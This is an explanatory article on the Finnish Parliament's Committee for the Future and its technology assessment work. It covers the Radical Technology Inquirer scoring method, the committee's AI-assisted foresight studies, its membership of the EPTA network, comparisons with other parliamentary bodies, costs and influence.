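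Neural networks and deep learning came first in 2018. They received 20 points in each of four networks: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. They also received 10 points in each of seven networks, including health care and logistics, 5 in each of seven more, and 3 each in energy and materials. The total was 80 + 70 + 35 + 6 = 191. Their maturity was 5, because companies were still developing production versions, so the final score was 191 × 5 = 955. Autonomous cars and trucks came second with 670.

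The points measure the size of an effect, whether good or bad. Laser weapons, for instance, received a point in logistics because they could disrupt traffic. Technologies with many uses also score higher than those with one important use. Linturi and colleagues illustrate this with cloud computing, which scored 399, and the prevention and cure of dementia, which scored 132. But the two had 57 and 44 points before multiplication for maturity, so most of the gap comes from maturity. The multiplication gives a technology at step 6 twice the weight of one at step 3, but the definitions of the steps do not support such an exact ratio.

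The 2013 edition used a different formula, which multiplied the points from the networks by the sum of five other ratings, including Finnish expertise and Finnish companies' access to the market. A technology could therefore rank higher because Finland was well placed to sell it. The impact scores were "ad hoc judgments of four evaluators": the three authors and Olli Hietanen, then the committee's permanent expert. In 2018 the authors dropped the Finnish ratings from the formula, and their online group and 88 experts in 12 workshops reviewed the results.

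The Committee for the Future's 2018 edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, was also more directly concerned with legislation. It contains 100 legislative objectives for making the technologies easier to adopt, and 200 possible future professions. The City of Helsinki used the report in long-term planning, and the committee has often referred to it in its statements. Later reports applied the same framework to genetic engineering, the COVID-19 pandemic and sustainable development.

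### Bringing in AI

The method took a lot of work and relied heavily on two people's judgement. In their 2022 paper, Linturi and colleagues acknowledged both problems but rejected AI as a solution because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs and imagining new ways to meet them. In 2024, Linturi and Höyssä were nevertheless helping to test AI as a solution.

The pilot ran from September 2024 to March 2025, according to EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, and covered only humanoid robots. In *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025) aimed to anticipate the robots' effects and find out whether AI could do part of the work. The Committee for the Future (2025) published the 272-page report with a detailed account of how the team used AI.

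Researchers at the University of Turku collected the evidence on eleven robot projects themselves, and Linturi wrote the description of the technology. The team then used two language models, OpenAI's GPT o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three main steps:

- They refined the descriptions of the twenty networks from 2018 so that the models could work with them.
- GPT o1 listed possible effects of the robots on each network in two separate passes. Claude made a third pass to look for anything missing, especially harmful effects, because the earlier lists had been too positive.
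- Claude scored the effects on the scale from 1 to 20.

AI also helped with translation, drafting and the policy section. The researchers reviewed the results in workshops and checked the policy analysis for factual errors and misreadings of the data. They left some doubtful effects in the report so that readers could judge the AI's work. Unlike in 2018, no outside stakeholders reviewed the results. The committee did hear an expert statement from VTT in February 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight* (Suominen, 2025), but it was about the use of AI in foresight generally.

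The team concluded that AI had identified effects more comprehensively than experts had with the same method, and in a fraction of the time. The claim about speed is easy to believe, but the one about quality is harder to assess because no group of experts did the same task for comparison and the people who designed the test also judged the results. The study also found that robots would bring significant change to all twenty networks. Without another technology for comparison, it is difficult to tell how much of this finding is due to the robots and how much to the models' tendency to report an effect wherever the researchers told them to look.

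After the pilot, the committee published a full AI-assisted edition in 2026. According to EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, AI was now used in most steps, including the search for new technologies, which people had done by hand in the pilot. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the hundred technologies into twelve groups and has a 90-page summary and more than 2,000 pages of appendices.

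The appendices were designed mainly for AI systems to read. Linturi built a version of ChatGPT that answers questions about them, and readers can download the material and build their own, although the quality of the answers depends on the model. The appendices include sources, maturity ratings and scoring criteria, so a reader can check an individual score. Checking every score would be much harder, since there are again 2,000 combinations of technology and network, compared with 20 in the pilot. EPTA's account of the project does not mention workshops with outside experts like those of 2018.

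### Testing the rankings against events

Parliament commissioned one early test, in which Linturi checked in 2016 how far the technologies scored in 2013 had progressed. The 25 with the highest scores had matured fastest on average, followed by the next 25, and so on down the list, although there were "some clear misses".

This result is encouraging, but the test was limited. Linturi was checking a ranking he had helped to make, after only three years. The original scores already included expected maturity and current research activity, so one would expect the leading technologies to develop faster. The test also measured technical progress, not the effects on society that the method is meant to anticipate. In a further comparison in 2018, passenger transport had moved fastest towards its challenger regime and help for disabled people slowest. But this compared the study's own scores from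 two editions, and the scoring rules had changed in between.

The choice of neural networks as the leading technology in 2018 looks very good in hindsight, because large language models are built on them. By contrast, none of the hundred headings in the 2013 edition mentions neural networks or machine learning, and one of the closest, "predictive analytics based on self-organizing data", received only two stars out of four.

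Humanoid robots are a useful test of timing. In 2013 "a walking robot with hands" received four stars, and Vähämäki wrote in the preface that the hundred solutions had to be available by 2020. The committee rated humanoid robots at step 3, a laboratory prototype, in 2018 and at only step 5 in 2025, when the first models were coming onto the market.

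## Membership of the European network and comparison with other parliaments

The Committee for the Future represents Finland in EPTA, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network. Most of its counterparts are research institutes or expert offices. In 2002 Osmo Kuusi visited five of them and concluded that Finland needed an expert unit too.

### What EPTA does

EPTA's *Organisational rules* date the network's formal start to 1990, but Nentwich (2016) gives 1992 in a talk to the Finnish committee, *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) Network*. A council of MPs and members of the institutes' advisory boards decides who can join. A different member holds the presidency each year and hosts a directors' meeting, a conference and a council meeting.

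Much of the exchange is practical. When the directors met in Thessaloniki in April 2026, they compared how they use AI tools in their work, according to EPTA's *Directors' Meeting in Thessaloniki 2026* (2026). They also chose sustainable mobility as the theme of that year's joint report. For this report, members describe the situation in their own countries, and the MPs who attend the autumn conference receive a synthesis of their answers. Members don't have to contribute. According to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), 19 took part in that report, when the network had 14 full and 11 associate members. The network also keeps a shared database of projects and policy briefs.

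Three or more members can start a larger joint project if they leave it open to the others, but they alone are responsible for the results. Members help pay for the meetings, joint projects and website. EPTA's rules do not provide for it to fund members' own studies or check their quality, so membership could not solve the Finnish committee's two main problems.

### How a committee of MPs qualifies

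The council agreed the conditions for full membership in Helsinki in October 2001 and amended them in Vienna in 2016. A full member must:

- operate in Europe, as the Council of Europe defines it;
- work on technology assessment or related activities;
- serve a parliament;
- have its own budget and secretariat;
- be competent in questions with a scientific and technological side;
- apply in writing.

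An organisation that does not meet the network's requirements for location, budget and secretariat, or competence can become an associate. Associates take part in all its activities but have no vote in the council.

The Finnish committee meets these conditions fairly easily. The rules accept permanent parliamentary committees, and the phrase "related activities" can cover its work on the future. It has a secretariat and decides how to spend its own research money, although Parliament's general budget covers its administration. It meets the competence condition least clearly, because its members are politicians and most of the expertise comes from outside. But the rules do not require a member institution to have scientists on its staff or to be independent of politicians.

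Some of the scientific institutes found it harder to serve a parliament. The Austrian member, ITA, belongs to the Academy of Sciences. It was only an observer in the early 2000s, which Kuusi attributed to its weak links with MPs, but has since become a full member.

EPTA's *Finland* page does not give the date the committee joined. It probably joined between 1996, when it took on technology assessment, and 2001, when Finland held the presidency. That year the directors met in Kuusamo and the conference took place in Parliament. Kuusi was largely responsible for the conference programme. Finland's recent contributions to the shared database include the AI-assisted study of humanoid robots and the 2026 edition of the Radical Technology Inquirer.

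EPTA reported 23 members in November 2026. Its rules list 12 full members, including Finland, and 11 associates. That list may be out of date, because it leaves out Luxembourg, which took over the presidency for 2027 from Greece. The Danish Board of Technology, long the model for public participation, is now a foundation and only an associate. Greece and France, both full members, also rely on politicians, as Finland does. The Greek member is a parliamentary committee too, and a senator presides over the French office.

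### Six bodies compared

Kuusi visited TAB in Germany, ITA in Austria, TA-Swiss in Switzerland, the Danish Board of Technology and the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). He rated these institutes and the Finnish committee on twelve points, and people from the five institutes commented on the ratings in 2003. The table shows four of the points.

| Body | Usual length of a project | Emphasis, in Kuusi's view | Part played by MPs | Control of quality |
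|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB (Germany) | About 30 months | Mainly threats | Choose subjects and act as rapporteurs | Scientific director of the research institute |
| ITA (Austria) | About 18 months | Even | Little contact | Members of the Academy of Sciences and ITA's researchers |
| TA-Swiss | About 24 months for studies | Mainly threats | One interest group among several | A panel of experts for each project |
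| Danish Board of Technology | 4–18 months for wider assessments | Slightly more on threats | One interest group among several | Open debate and opposing experts |
| POST (UK) | 1–3 months for short notes, up to a year for longer studies | Even | A board made up mainly of MPs chooses subjects and discusses results | POST itself, with outside reviewers |
| Committee for the Future (Finland) | About 18 months | Somewhat more on opportunities | Choose subjects and take an active part | No clear practice |

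The institutes disputed Kuusi's ratings of their emphasis, and he printed their versions beside his own. TAB and the Danish Board said they covered threats and opportunities alike. Kuusi kept his view of TAB after reading its reports, especially those on gene technology, even though the MPs who designed TAB had said that early warnings were not its purpose. He thought the Finnish preference for opportunities came partly from the committee's wider work on the future.

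Kuusi was also assessing his own work. He had taken part in all seven Finnish projects of the 1999–2003 term, and Sitra, which had employed him, commissioned the comparison. None of the interviewees he names spoke for Finland. He had little evidence of media coverage beyond what the institutes told him. However, his ratings of the Finnish committee are not flattering, so the greater risk of bias is in his recommendation of more permanent posts for experts like himself.

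Finnish MPs were unusually close to the assessment work. An ITA researcher in Austria told Kuusi that taking part in assessments could harm MPs when their parties ranked candidates for an election. Kuusi thought that close involvement put neutrality at risk, but his own evidence from Britain suggests that assessment can stay neutral when MPs are closely involved. POST had excellent relations with MPs and, in his judgement, had kept its independence and critical approach.

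To protect its neutrality, TAB was run at a distance from the Bundestag by a research institute in Karlsruhe, which had won the five-year contract three times in a row. This arrangement also kept party politics out of recruitment. Any committee or political group in the Bundestag could propose a subject, TAB checked whether the study was necessary, and the responsible committee approved about one proposal in three. Finland was the only one of the six countries where scientists had no part in running the assessment body, although MPs had contact with them through Tutkas and the Committee for the Future's hearings.

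The Finnish committee did no better on public participation, as it held no public hearings. TAB and POST held none either, but hearings with citizens were the Danish Board's basic method, and TA-Swiss also held them. The Danish Board also invited MPs, individuals, companies and organisations to suggest subjects, and chose eight of the 172 suggestions it received for 2002.

### What the work cost

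Kuusi's cost figures come from slightly different years:

| Body | Annual cost | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for the Future | About €203,000 (€130,000 from Parliament and €73,000 from Sitra) | 1999–2003 |
| POST | About €300,000 | 2000 |
| Danish Board of Technology | About €1.7 million | Around 2002 |
| TAB | €2,045,000 | 2002 |

Finland therefore spent about a tenth as much as Germany. TAB produced more studies, so the gap per project was smaller, and Kuusi estimated that a full project in Finland cost about a quarter as much as one in Germany. The €130,000 is his rough estimate. It is more than double what Parliament had set aside each year when the work began, and it excludes contributions from VTT and the universities.

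Finland compares less favourably with Britain than with Germany. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mostly wrote short notes, which allowed it to employ a director, three scientific advisers and a secretary for about €100,000 a year more than the Finnish committee spent. By 2003 it had grown to nine people. The Finnish committee commissioned long reports on broad subjects, so its lack of permanent specialists was due partly to its choice of what to produce, as well as to its small budget.

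Sitra's support later ended. *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future* (Tiihonen, 2011) gives the 2011 budget for research, printing and translation as €73,000, plus €5,000 a month for a special expert. Over a full year this comes to €133,000, about a third less than the earlier total even before inflation, and it had to cover all the committee's studies. There was no longer any money to translate reports into English. The committee's 2013 profile for EPTA calls the budget "modest", but neither the profile nor the later interview with the committee's adviser Maria Höyssä gives a newer figure.

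### The argument over a separate unit

Miettinen and colleagues warned in 1999 that Finnish technology assessment might remain "a small scale and amateur enterprise". They thought Parliament might never build the experience it needed because it had no permanent staff and used a new contractor for each study. Participants in the first projects disagreed about how much of a problem the changing contractors were. The final report on computers in education suggested that using different contractors could help the committee find the best approach. Ahti Salo, who worked on the plant gene study, feared that it would scatter what people had learned.

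Kuusi worried more about a sudden loss of credibility. He thought the committee had come close to one in autumn 2001, during the dispute over the Energy 2010 project. To prevent this, he proposed a unit with enough technical and social expertise to follow every main field of technology. It would combine technology assessment with foresight and serve ministries, companies and the public as well as Parliament. He regarded the size of POST's staff in 2000 as the absolute minimum for good work over the long term.

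The most likely hosts were the Finland Futures Research Centre, VTT's Group for Technology Studies, the Government Institute for Economic Research and a laboratory at the Helsinki University of Technology. Kuusi also considered Sitra and Tekes, the national technology agency, but both mainly funded research and did not carry it out. Sitra's director, Antti Hautamäki, wrote in the foreword that paying for permanent organisations did not suit its role as a pioneer.

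The MP Jyrki Kasvi had defended politicians' lack of objectivity as long as the reports showed a range of views. But he called public inactivity the system's greatest weakness and said the committee had much to learn from Denmark. He wanted a permanent procedure to guarantee quality, with permanent funding, before the 2007 election. Kasvi and Kuusi agreed on most of the faults and differed mainly over how much politicians' involvement endangered the work.

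Kasvi's defence addresses political bias but not scientific error, since MPs from every party can overlook a bad risk estimate. It also depends on the parties disagreeing about technology. Miettinen and colleagues had found that none of them questioned the national policy of building an information society, so a committee drawn from all parties could still produce a narrow range of views on it.

Parliament did not create the unit. By 2011 the committee was planning closer ties with the futures centre in Turku and a pool of professors who could help with its studies. Tiihonen, who prepared the 2011 review with Kuusi and Olli Hietanen, warned that these ties would "not automatically solve the problem of quality work". The plan continues on a smaller scale through Höyssä's part-time post at the Turku centre.

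### How much influence the committee has

Most outside research looks at the committee as a whole, so it offers only indirect evidence about technology assessment. Arter sent the 17 members a questionnaire in January 2000, and 12 replied. Of these, 73 per cent thought the committee had been reasonably or very successful in bringing a long-term view to Parliament's decisions, and almost 82 per cent said the same about stimulating public debate. The members were judging their own work, however, and Kasvi and Kuusi both thought the media paid little attention to the assessments. None of the members believed the committee had high status among other MPs. A senior parliamentary official told Arter that the committee had no direct effect on everyday legislation.

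Tiihonen was more worried in the 2011 review, describing MPs' dwindling interest as a serious threat to the committee's future. Ambitious members might feel they had no influence there, or find the work dull or poor in quality, and bad press would put them off further. One possible solution was to let the committee handle bills with very long-term effects, such as those on universities or genetically modified plants. This would give members more power, but it could turn the committee from a think tank into an ordinary legislative committee, and the review advised against taking on legal matters routinely.

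Much of the committee's 2013 profile for EPTA repeats the review word for word, but it leaves out the warning about MPs' interest. The profile describes the committee's most important impact as "having and using visionary power". As evidence, it notes that a government programme adopted the title of one of the committee's reports almost unchanged, and that former chair Jyrki Katainen became Prime Minister. These facts show that the committee had access to power, but not that an assessment changed a decision.

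Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, identify three ways the committee can affect policy: it brings more people and ideas into foresight, makes the Government explain its long-term plans in public, and gives citizens a way to take part. In 2013, for instance, the committee used an online platform to collect suggestions for a law on off-road traffic. The study drew on 18 interviews with people from the committee, Parliament's administration and the Prime Minister's Office. Interviewees said that ministries generally thought well of the committee's reports.

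Koskimaa and Raunio looked for possible routes of influence and did not measure their effect. They judge the committee's direct influence on policy to have been "selective at best". Most of their interviewees also worked in or close to the system they were describing. Still, the ministries' good opinion suggests that the sudden collapse Kuusi feared has not happened. The small scale that worried Miettinen and colleagues has persisted.

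In advice to the committee in May 2022, Kuusi linked its influence to its survival. He had asked officials and MPs in other countries why their countries had rejected or abandoned similar committees, and found that the main reason was governments' fear of a rival. In South Korea, he wrote, this fear had confined a committee to work that did not interest its members. He thought Finland's committee had lasted because it had a workable division of labour with the Government, and because almost any parties might end up in a coalition together, which encouraged them to discuss the future constructively. His explanation relies on his memory of private conversations, but it fits the Finnish evidence. It implies that a committee must be important enough to attract ambitious MPs without seeming to threaten the Government.

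Other parliaments have copied the committee's work on the future more readily than they have combined such work with technology assessment. Koskimaa and Raunio count eight parliaments with committees for the future, including those of Austria and Chile. Only Finland's committee is on EPTA's member list. Austria belongs to the network through ITA, and Chile through an advisory service in its parliamentary library.
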